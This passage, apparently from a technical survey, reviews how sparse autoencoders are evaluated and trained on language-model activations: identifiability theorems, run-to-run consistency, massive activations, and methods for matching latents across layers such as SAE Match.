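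A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data even when its dictionary misses most of the true directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activation vectors made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 directions and still explained about 67% of the variance, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, at least in this easier case.

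Another test replaces x with x̂ inside the language model and measures how much worse its predictions become. The usual quantity is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, convert the result to a score called loss recovered:

(H* − H_0) / (H − H_0).

Here H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H_0 is its loss when x is replaced by zeros. Unlike unexplained variance, this score measures the effect on the model's predictions, which can be large even for a small component of x. But setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If H is 2 and H_0 is 12, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.2 scores 98%. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions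 substituted, GPT-4's loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Cross-entropy is also an average over all tokens, so it barely changes when the reconstruction misses a feature that matters only on rare tokens.

Sparse probing tests individual latents. Researchers take texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and pick the few latents whose average activity differs most between the two sets. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with one latent suggests that the dictionary has isolated the property. But the test covers only properties with labelled data, which correspond to a small part of any large dictionary. It also cannot show that the latent is inactive on other kinds of text.

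In automated interpretability, which needs no such labels, a language model describes a latent from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The description is scored on these predictions, but broad descriptions can score too well. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high score.

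### Dead, split and absorbed latents

Some latents stop being active early in training and never recover. If a latent is zero on every token, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, so training does not change them. These dead latents were a serious problem in early large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in their dictionary of 4 million and 65% in their dictionary of 34 million. A few of these may have represented features too rare to appear in the sample.

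Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a second loss. The second loss gives the dead latents something to learn from by using them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary uses several latents for what a smaller one represents with a single latent. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematical text, and a larger one might have separate latents for algebra, geometry and probability. He et al. treat splitting as a way to discover new features. But it also makes the number of "features" in a layer depend on dictionary size, and some of the divisions may be arbitrary.

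Arbitrary divisions are easiest to see when a feature is curved, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, and more latents meant shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss. A larger autoencoder could therefore use its extra latents on one common curved feature instead of finding rarer features.

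How much this matters depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of different features that m latents represent grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)), so larger dictionaries capture fewer features per latent. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million captured only 3 million features. But when they trained autoencoders on artificial curved features that also varied in strength, the loss stopped improving early and the problem did not appear. They do not know which case is closer to real networks.

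In feature absorption, a latent for a general property is inactive on some tokens that have the property, because a more specific latent already encodes it there. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" along u and "snake" along v, with u and v perpendicular, and the token "snake" has both at strength 1. Two latents can reconstruct u + v with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the column (u + v)/√2 can reconstruct it at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. This also uses one active latent instead of two, so the newer sparsity rules favour it as well. The "starts with S" latent then stays inactive on "snake", although the network still represents the first letter there. Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a latent might be active on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason.

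Absorption can distort comparisons between layers. If the autoencoder at layer 6 absorbs the first letter into "snake" and the one at layer 7 does not, comparing active tokens would make the feature seem to first appear on that word at layer 7, even if the network carried it through both layers.

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. They train several nested dictionaries at once, so the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct x on their own. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore cannot depend on a specific latent that exists only in a larger one. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, absorption worsened with dictionary size for every other type of autoencoder, but only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. However, their reconstruction error was somewhat higher.

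### What large dictionaries contain

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that reconstructed at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The researchers found latents for places such as the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, transport infrastructure and security flaws in code. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the dictionaries' training data was all text. The latent for security flaws was active on faulty code and on general discussion of such flaws. Rarer concepts tended to get a latent of their own only in larger dictionaries. The researchers also found latents related to lying and deception, but warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent lying without ever lying.

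Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, and the researchers published results for one layer of each. Open collections of autoencoders cover more layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most with between 16,000 and 131,000 latents and some with about a million. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, in two sizes at each of four places in each of 32 layers. These collections let other researchers compare layers without training every autoencoder themselves.

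### Comparisons with simpler methods

Striking latents do not show that an autoencoder was worth training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name or identifying happy messages. They trained classifiers on latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activation vectors. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with the latent-based classifiers among the options and once without.

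With plenty of data, the latent-based classifier was the best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected it to help more in difficult conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They found no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes or with wrong labels. When the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, the latent-based classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

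Results were similar for steering, or changing a model's activations to change its output. Wu and colleagues tried to get Gemma models to include particular concepts in their answers, and both prompting and fine-tuning worked better than raising the strength of a latent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in response to findings like these.

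Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training makes much difference. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values, and a "soft-frozen" version in which each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

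The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. A random column in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that direction, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. Sparse probing also picks the best few of 73,728 latents, some of which may match a concept by chance. Still, the results of Korznikov and colleagues show that a good score on these tests does not establish that a latent is a feature of the network.

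The tests are also unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction often did not improve results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders scored well on several measures meant to show whether concepts are kept separate. Chanin (2026) later audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One test zeroes some latents to remove a bias from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession. Another checks whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. When 500 latents were zeroed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

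Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, but not the result on absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

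Defenders reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders do poorly when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer. A classifier trained on latents can hardly have more information than one trained on x, because the latents are computed from x. But logistic regression needs labelled examples, so it cannot produce a list of concepts that nobody thought to label. Movva and colleagues used latents to find what predicts clicks on news headlines, and the candidates included references to protest and "how to" questions. Peng and colleagues count this and similar work on explaining a model's outputs as successes.

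This is a reasonable distinction, but it does not settle whether autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents for a kind of discovery, looking for misleading patterns and mislabelled examples in datasets, and found that simpler methods could do about as well. Success at discovery also does not show that latents match the network's own features. A researcher can check on new headlines whether references to protest predict clicks, and the answer will be useful even if the latent that led to the check was an accident of training. But a claim that a feature persists from one layer to the next cannot be checked independently in this way unless the latents at both layers correspond to something the network represents.

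## When one layer's features can be recovered

Latents can correspond to a network's own features only if the activation vectors determine a unique dictionary. When the dictionary is known, the tests described earlier can guarantee that the sparse code is unique. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the dictionary, so an alternative explanation of the data can differ in both the dictionary D and the code z.

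A dictionary is identifiable if the data admit no other, up to reordering and rescaling of its columns. Those two changes are harmless because they leave every reconstruction as it was. Without a limit on the number of active latents, no dictionary would be identifiable, since

x = Dz = (DA)(A⁻¹z)

for every invertible m-by-m matrix A. Most choices of A turn a code with a few active latents into one with thousands, and a limit on k rules those out. The dictionary is identifiable if the limit rules out every A except the harmless ones.

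### A wrong dictionary with no error

Suppose a layer represents legal text along u = (1, 0) and formal tone along v = (0, 1), and the two always occur together in the training data. If their strengths are also always equal, every activation vector is a multiple of (1, 1). A single latent in that direction reconstructs all of them, and nothing in the data shows that there are two features.

Now let the strengths a and b vary independently, so that x = (a, b). Replace u with u′ = (0.8, −0.6) and keep v. Then

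x = 1.25a·u′ + (0.75a + b)·v.

For example, (2, 1) becomes 2.5u′ + 2.5v. The reconstruction is exact, the strengths are positive and two latents are active, just as with the true dictionary. Only a token with legal text and no formal tone could expose the mistake, because the wrong dictionary needs two latents for (1, 0) instead of one.

An L1 penalty would rule out u′, because the strengths add up to 2a + b instead of a + b. But for the same reason that it encourages absorption, it would favour another wrong dictionary, which keeps u and v and adds a merged column along (1, 1).

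### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply an older uniqueness theorem to sparse autoencoders. The theorem assumes that the dictionary D never maps two different codes with k or fewer active features to the same vector. Under this assumption, the vectors D produces from some finite set of codes are enough to determine D, except for the order and scale of its columns. Any other dictionary that meets the same condition and fits those vectors with equally sparse codes must be D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

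The list in the theorem has k·C² codes, where C is the number of ways to choose k columns from m. That is 940,800 codes for 16 columns and k = 3, and roughly 10^195 for 4,096 columns and k = 40. Far fewer seem to be enough. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 50,000 vectors, each combining 3 of 16 directions in 8 dimensions, and the learned columns had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones.

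They argue that TopK training pushes an autoencoder towards the conditions of the theorem, partly because a good encoder should return z when given Dz. But O'Neill and colleagues' proof implies that no one-pass encoder can do this for every code when features outnumber dimensions. So the theorem helps explain why TopK dictionaries might match, but does not guarantee that they will.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and codes after reordering and sign changes. Researchers can test this definition on a real network. Such agreement is necessary for recovering the true features but not sufficient, because two runs could agree perfectly on the single latent that merges legal text and formal tone.

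Their theorem makes several assumptions about the two runs:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation vector with an error of at most ε.
- If one pools the active latents of any two tokens, D roughly preserves the length of every code on that pool. This is restricted isometry again, but only for combinations that occur in the data.
- Each latent is sometimes the only one that two tokens have in common, and any two latents are sometimes active on separate tokens that have none in common. This excludes latents that always occur together.
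- For each set of active latents, the strengths vary enough to fill a k-dimensional region, which excludes the case where a and b are always equal.

The two dictionaries, and the two sets of codes, then differ by amounts that shrink to zero as ε does.

Real autoencoders are far from that limit. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on layer 12 of the small language model Pythia-160M, after scaling each activation vector to length 1. The average squared error was 0.166, about a sixth of the vector's squared length. The theorem also requires an error bound that holds for almost every vector, which an average does not provide.

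The isometry condition comes closer to holding. To measure it, they take the 80 latents with the largest readings on a token and compute

R = average of (λ_i − 1)²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S and D_S contains the 80 columns. R is zero if the columns are perpendicular. Eighty random directions in the 768 dimensions of this model would give about 0.10. The TopK dictionary had 0.183, and adding a penalty on R to a variant of it brought the value down to 0.114. The theorem depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1, however, which can be much worse than the average.

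Two runs can also learn the same dictionary but produce different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. In the triangle of three directions in a plane, for example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) give the same vector.

### What the training loss rewards

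Even if only one dictionary fits the data with sparse codes, training may produce a different one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, using a simplified autoencoder with no biases, no sparsity penalty and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assume that x is an exact sum of feature directions, that features are independent, and that each feature is zero with probability S.

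The autoencoder provably recovers every feature as the sparsity S approaches 1, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The true directions then minimise the loss, and they are the only solution if there are exactly as many latents as features. When features are less sparse, an autoencoder with the right directions can still return the wrong feature strengths.

In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8 in a layer with two dimensions. Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, so the layer's activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly even though the last two are each wrong by 0.8. Let r be the error in the strengths and D the matrix of feature directions. The training loss is ‖Dr‖², which is zero here because the two errors cancel. Measuring recovery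 would require ‖r‖², which is 1.28 here but can't be computed without the true strengths.

No decoder could do better in this example, since 1 and 0.8 cannot be worked out from their difference. In another example from Cui and colleagues, the encoder causes part of the error. Three features arranged in a triangle have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. A solver that allows no negative strengths could find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) for the same vector, which keeps the two stronger features but still misses the weakest.

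Their conditions limit how far the recovery theorem applies to language models. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive inner products between them, so the theorem cannot cover a layer with 16 times as many features as dimensions. They also claim that when the features form opposite pairs or polygons, the true directions minimise the loss at any sparsity, even if there are spare latents. This seems too strong. Four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, whereas the three true directions in the triangle example leave an error. With no limit on active latents, the wrong dictionary would therefore have a lower loss.

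As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error by coordinate, giving less weight to coordinates that mix more features. They report that this makes the latents more interpretable. This weighting probably suits neurons better than the residual stream, because rotating the residual stream would change which features each coordinate mixes without changing what the network does.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the analysis to separate encoder and decoder weights, and to transcoders and crosscoders. They also let S approach 1, so that the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors on each feature alone. This sum is zero whenever the autoencoder can rebuild each feature's direction. If latents outnumber features, many dictionaries can do this, including some that contain none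 of the true directions.

Training can also stop at a solution that reconstructs its inputs poorly. For example, with two perpendicular features, two latents and k = 1, latent 1 may be active for both features and output (0.5, 0.5) each time, while latent 2 is dead. The squared errors on the two features then add up to 1, and no change to latent 1 alone can reduce the total, so the autoencoder stays there unless something revives latent 2.

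Tang and colleagues prove that points like this exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce in which at least one latent responds to several features. At these points, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss if each latent still responds to the same features. Some of these points may be saddle points, which training can leave by changing both at once. When they restarted dead latents in an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, its final loss was lower, which fits their account.

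### Training with a recovery guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, change the training method instead. They model each activation vector as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and the features may outnumber the dimensions. Their algorithm, bias adaptation, lowers a latent's bias during training when the latent is active too often and raises it when the latent is rarely active, while gradient descent adjusts the other weights. They prove that this algorithm recovers every feature under their model.

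The guarantee depends on how often latents are active. Let f be the share of tokens on which a feature occurs, p the share on which a latent is active, and d the number of dimensions in the layer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the latent can learn the feature if p is between f and the smaller of √f and d·f. For a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, p can range from 0.01% to 1%.

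The range is narrower when d, the number of dimensions in the layer, is smaller than the square root of the number of features. Chen and colleagues expect real layers to fall into this harder case because those layers have many more features than dimensions. But by their formula, a layer with 4,096 dimensions would need more than about 17 million features to do so, and nobody knows how many features such a layer has.

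Because feature frequencies are also unknown, the practical version divides the latents into ten groups, with target frequencies from 10% to 0.01%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, it matched TopK's balance of sparsity and reconstruction error, and its latents were more consistent between runs than TopK's. The proof covers the basic algorithm on artificial data, so the language model results are separate evidence.

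### Assumptions that real activations break

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Every token about snakes is also about animals, so two tokens that share a snake feature also share an animal feature. The true features would therefore fail even Nelson and colleagues' weaker condition, that each latent is sometimes the only one two tokens share. But their condition applies to the learned codes, so an autoencoder that absorbs "animal" into "snake" could satisfy it, and two training runs could then learn the same absorbed version.

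The limit S → 1 also requires each token to have at most one active feature, which does not follow from each feature being rare. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 artificial features, each active 1% of the time. On average, about ten are active at once, and only one vector in 2,300 has exactly one active feature. Autoencoders for language models typically use between 30 and 300 active latents per token, so theorems that assume isolated features apply to almost none of their data.

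Real features also differ enormously in frequency. A feature that occurs on one token in 100 million would appear only about ten times in a billion tokens of training data. Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs depended on how often latents were active, both on artificial data and on a language model. A curved feature, such as a circle representing the days of the week, has no single direction to recover.

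### Agreement between training runs

The easiest test is to retrain an autoencoder on the same data with different random starting values. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose did this for Llama-3-8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. In contrast, Song and colleagues report a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. The score is the average absolute cosine between the columns of two dictionaries, paired one to one to make that average as high as possible.

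These figures are not directly comparable. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that 60% of the pairs match perfectly and the other 40% have a cosine of 0.5. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if another run has a column whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. They compared runs on ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and typically found that about half of the latents were shared.

It is also unclear which type of autoencoder learns the most consistent features. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 artificial features, TopK scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and a standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. The test used only eight dimensions, where two random dictionaries of that size would probably score around 0.6, so the standard autoencoder may have learned very little. But TopK had the advantage of using the correct k. Paulo and Belrose found that at similar sparsity, ReLU autoencoders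 with an L1 penalty share more features between runs than TopK autoencoders do. In a 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also rate L1 as consistent and TopK as inconsistent.

Codes may differ even when the dictionaries agree fairly well. Nelson and colleagues compared both dictionaries and codes on Pythia-160M. To measure support agreement, they matched latents by direction, then divided the number active in both codes by the number active in either.

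| Autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Support agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Negative strengths and isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Negative strengths, isometry penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A support agreement of 0.40 means that only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token in one TopK run have an active counterpart in the other. The autoencoder with the lowest error had the lowest support agreement.

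On artificial data, the same five-step encoder gave nearly perfect agreement, with 0.999 for dictionaries and 0.997 for supports. TopK's dictionary agreement was 0.61. The comparison disadvantaged TopK because half of the feature strengths in the artificial data were negative, and TopK needs two opposite columns to represent a feature that can have either sign. The contrast with Pythia suggests that success on artificial data does not guarantee success on a real model.

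Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that many individual latents do not recur between runs, but the subspaces they span mostly do. Likewise, in the wrong dictionary for legal text and formal tone, u′ and v span the same plane as u and v. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

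### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that the latents that matter most to a model tended to be less reproducible in seven of their ten models. They ranked latents by how much the model's next-token loss rises when the latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause appears to be massive activations, unusually large values that occur in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Massive activations cause between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models to lie along a single direction.

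A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0) and its strength on some token is 100, one latent along (1, 0) is enough. Two latents along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, also give (100, 0), because their vertical parts cancel. With thousands of dimensions, such parts can cancel along endless directions, and different runs end up with different ones. Setting one of these two latents to zero leaves (50, 87) or (50, −87). The vertical error is large enough to damage the model's predictions, so the latent looks important.

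An L1 penalty would be 200 for the pair and 100 for the single latent. TopK does not penalize activation strength, and two latents fit easily within a limit of k = 64. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. But the autoencoder still used many latents for the dominant direction. The number partly aligned with it rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and 72% of these were now shared.

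A more direct repair removes the component along the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the seven affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain the instability at the top of the ranking, but not why so many ordinary latents don't recur.

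They also inflate reconstruction scores. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Some public collections largely avoid this problem, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where leaving out the dominant direction raises the unexplained share by only about 2–5%.

The size of the problem depends on depth, which matters for any comparison between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where 14% and 8% of the top 50 latents were shared without the repair. At the last layer, it held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents were shared without the repair. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from the same model. Only 3–4% of the crosscoders' top latents recurred between runs, and removing the dominant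 direction from both inputs raised this to 83–93%.

### Tests with planted features

Researchers also test autoencoders on data whose features they chose themselves, because agreement between runs cannot show that a dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues did this with the artificial vectors described earlier. Tang and colleagues' benchmark is easier in one respect, because it has only 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with 16,000 latents recovered 84–85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none.

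The zero scores are weak evidence about ReLU and JumpReLU in general, because neither autoencoder had learned a sparse code. The ReLU autoencoder had 2,787 active latents per vector and the JumpReLU one had 1,572, when only about ten features were present. A crosscoder recovered 56% of the features and a transcoder recovered 24%. Fixing some latents to true feature directions during training raised TopK's score by about three points, but this requires knowing those directions in advance.

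A smaller test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how misleading reconstruction error can be. Bal trained a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on its activations. Each feature was active 5% of the time, so usually about one was active at a time. For every feature, the TopK autoencoder with k = 4 learned a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With k = 13, reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but only 11% of the features had such a column.

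Bal then checked whether the matched latents were active when their features were present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents never were. In a well-trained one, the number was two. Some of these failures come from measuring matches by absolute cosine, as Song, Nelson and Tang and their colleagues all do. If two features have opposite directions, one column matches both perfectly, but a latent that can only be positive will be active for only one of them. In the published GPT-2 autoencoder that Bal also tested, seven of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven was inactive on its concept. These samples are too small to give a rate for real models, but they show that a latent can match a feature's direction without being active when the feature is present.

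### What this means for comparing layers

Suppose researchers train an autoencoder on layer 8 twice, and half of the latents from one run match latents from the other. If half also match between layer 8 and layer 9, the result is consistent with every feature persisting unchanged. Researchers therefore need the match rate between two runs on the same layer as a baseline. A lower rate between layers would suggest that something in the network changed. Both comparisons must use the same matching criterion, because the latents' directions and the tokens that activate them can agree to very different degrees, as they did in Pythia-160M.

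Matching can also overcount persistent features. If researchers start both autoencoders from the same random values, latents that die early will keep nearly identical columns and appear to persist. Using different starting values and excluding dead latents would avoid this. Merged latents are harder to detect. If legal text and formal tone always occur together, the autoencoders at both layers may learn one latent for the two features, and retraining would not reveal the mistake.

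Another control is to randomise the language model's weights and train the same autoencoders on its activations, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder. A transformer with random weights still adds each layer's output to the residual stream, so the identity of each token could remain readable through several layers. Latents for particular words might then match across layers even though the network has learned nothing. A high match rate in a trained model must therefore clearly exceed the rate in a random one to be evidence that learned features persist.

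Where individual latents do not recur, researchers could compare the subspaces spanned by groups of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' result suggests that these comparisons would be more stable, but they would support a weaker claim, that two layers share a group of directions, and would not show which feature within the group persists.

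## Linking dictionaries trained on separate layers

When each layer has its own autoencoder, latent 500 at layer 8 has no particular relation to latent 500 at layer 9, because the order of the columns in a dictionary is arbitrary. Researchers who want to measure whether features persist across layers must first work out which latents correspond. They can compare either the latents' weights or the tokens on which the latents are active.

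### Matching as an assignment problem

SAE Match, the method of Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compares weights. It pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another, so that the total squared distance between paired columns is as small as possible. For a column d_i at the first layer and e_j at the second,

‖d_i − e_j‖² = ‖d_i‖² + ‖e_j‖² − 2 d_i·e_j.

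Each column appears in exactly one pair, so the first two terms add up to the same total for every pairing. The best pairing is therefore the one with the largest sum of inner products. Finding it is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying every pairing.

With three latents there are only six pairings, so we can try them all. Take these columns at layers 8 and 9:

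d_1 = (1, 0, 0), d_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d_3 = (0, 0, 1)

e_1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0), e_2 = (0.8, −0.6, 0), e_3 = (0, 1, 0).

Their inner products are:

| | e_1 | e_2 | e_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| d_2 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| d_3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both d_1 and d_2 are closest to e_1. If d_1 is matched to e_1, the best remaining match for d_2 is e_3, and the total is 1.56. Matching d_2 to e_1 and d_1 to e_2 gives 1.74, the highest total of the six possible assignments. In this assignment, d_1 is not matched to its nearest column, and d_3 is matched to e_3 even though d_3 is perpendicular to every column at layer 9.

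Balagansky and colleagues also use the thresholds of JumpReLU autoencoders. They multiply each column by its latent's threshold θ and divide the latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, which makes every threshold 1. This "folding" leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because each strength shrinks by the same factor by which its column grows. But the quantity to maximise is now the sum of

θ_i θ′_j (d_i·e_j),

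where θ_i and θ′_j are the thresholds at the two layers. Suppose d_1 and e_1 have thresholds of 2 and all the others have thresholds of 1. Pairing d_1 with e_1 now contributes 3.84, and the best total is 4.44, with d_2 paired with e_3 and d_3 with e_2. The previous winner scores only 3.47.

Folding therefore gives priority to latents with high thresholds. Balagansky and colleagues justify it on the grounds that activation vectors grow from layer to layer and the thresholds grow with them. But uniform growth cannot change the best pairing of columns, because if every threshold at layer 9 doubled, all six totals would double too. This argument doesn't hold exactly for their full method, which also compares encoder weights, but they found that columns alone worked about as well as the full method and encoder weights alone worked poorly.

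To link distant layers, one can match each layer to the next and chain the results. This saves computation, but mistakes accumulate. If each step is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five steps in a chain are right only 59% of the time.

### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2

For Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues followed 100 paths across 16 layers, which gave about 1,600 comparisons per experiment. The website Neuronpedia has a short description of each latent, written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of matched latents and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". It labelled almost no pairs "same" in the early layers, and the number began to rise after layer 10. The probability that matched latents were active together followed a similar pattern but stayed above zero in the early layers.

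The researchers' main explanation is that the early autoencoders differ in sparsity. The average number of active latents is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, which leaves many latents at one layer without a counterpart at the next. When the researchers chose autoencoders with more similar sparsity, matching explained more of the next layer's variance. But uneven sparsity is probably not the whole explanation, because "same" labels were still rare from layer 5 to layer 10 in the original set, where the average stays between 68 and 77. The researchers also suggest that early latents are more polysemantic, which would make them hard to describe. If so, some early matches may be right even though their descriptions disagree.

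In a separate test, they matched latents at layers 10, 12 and 20 to those at every later layer. The descriptions of matched latents gradually became less similar with distance, but remained substantially similar for about five layers. Chained matches were nearly as good over short distances, especially late in the model, but worse over longer ones. Distance seems to be a problem for other methods too. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compared several methods on 100 sampled pairs at each of three distances, the longest being from the first layer to the last. It found that existing methods were less accurate than its own across many layers.

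Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation vector at one layer, gave each latent's activation strength to its match at the next layer, and rebuilt the vector with that layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this barely changed the model's loss. However, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well. The test is therefore better evidence that neighbouring late layers are alike than that the individual matches are right.

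One-to-one matching also can't represent a feature that splits, merges, appears or disappears, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents don't fit it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares dictionaries from a model before and after pruning. It uses three other matching rules with a minimum cosine similarity, usually 0.7. The loosest counts every latent whose nearest match reaches the minimum. Another requires the two latents to be each other's nearest match. The third matches the closest pair, removes both latents, and repeats.

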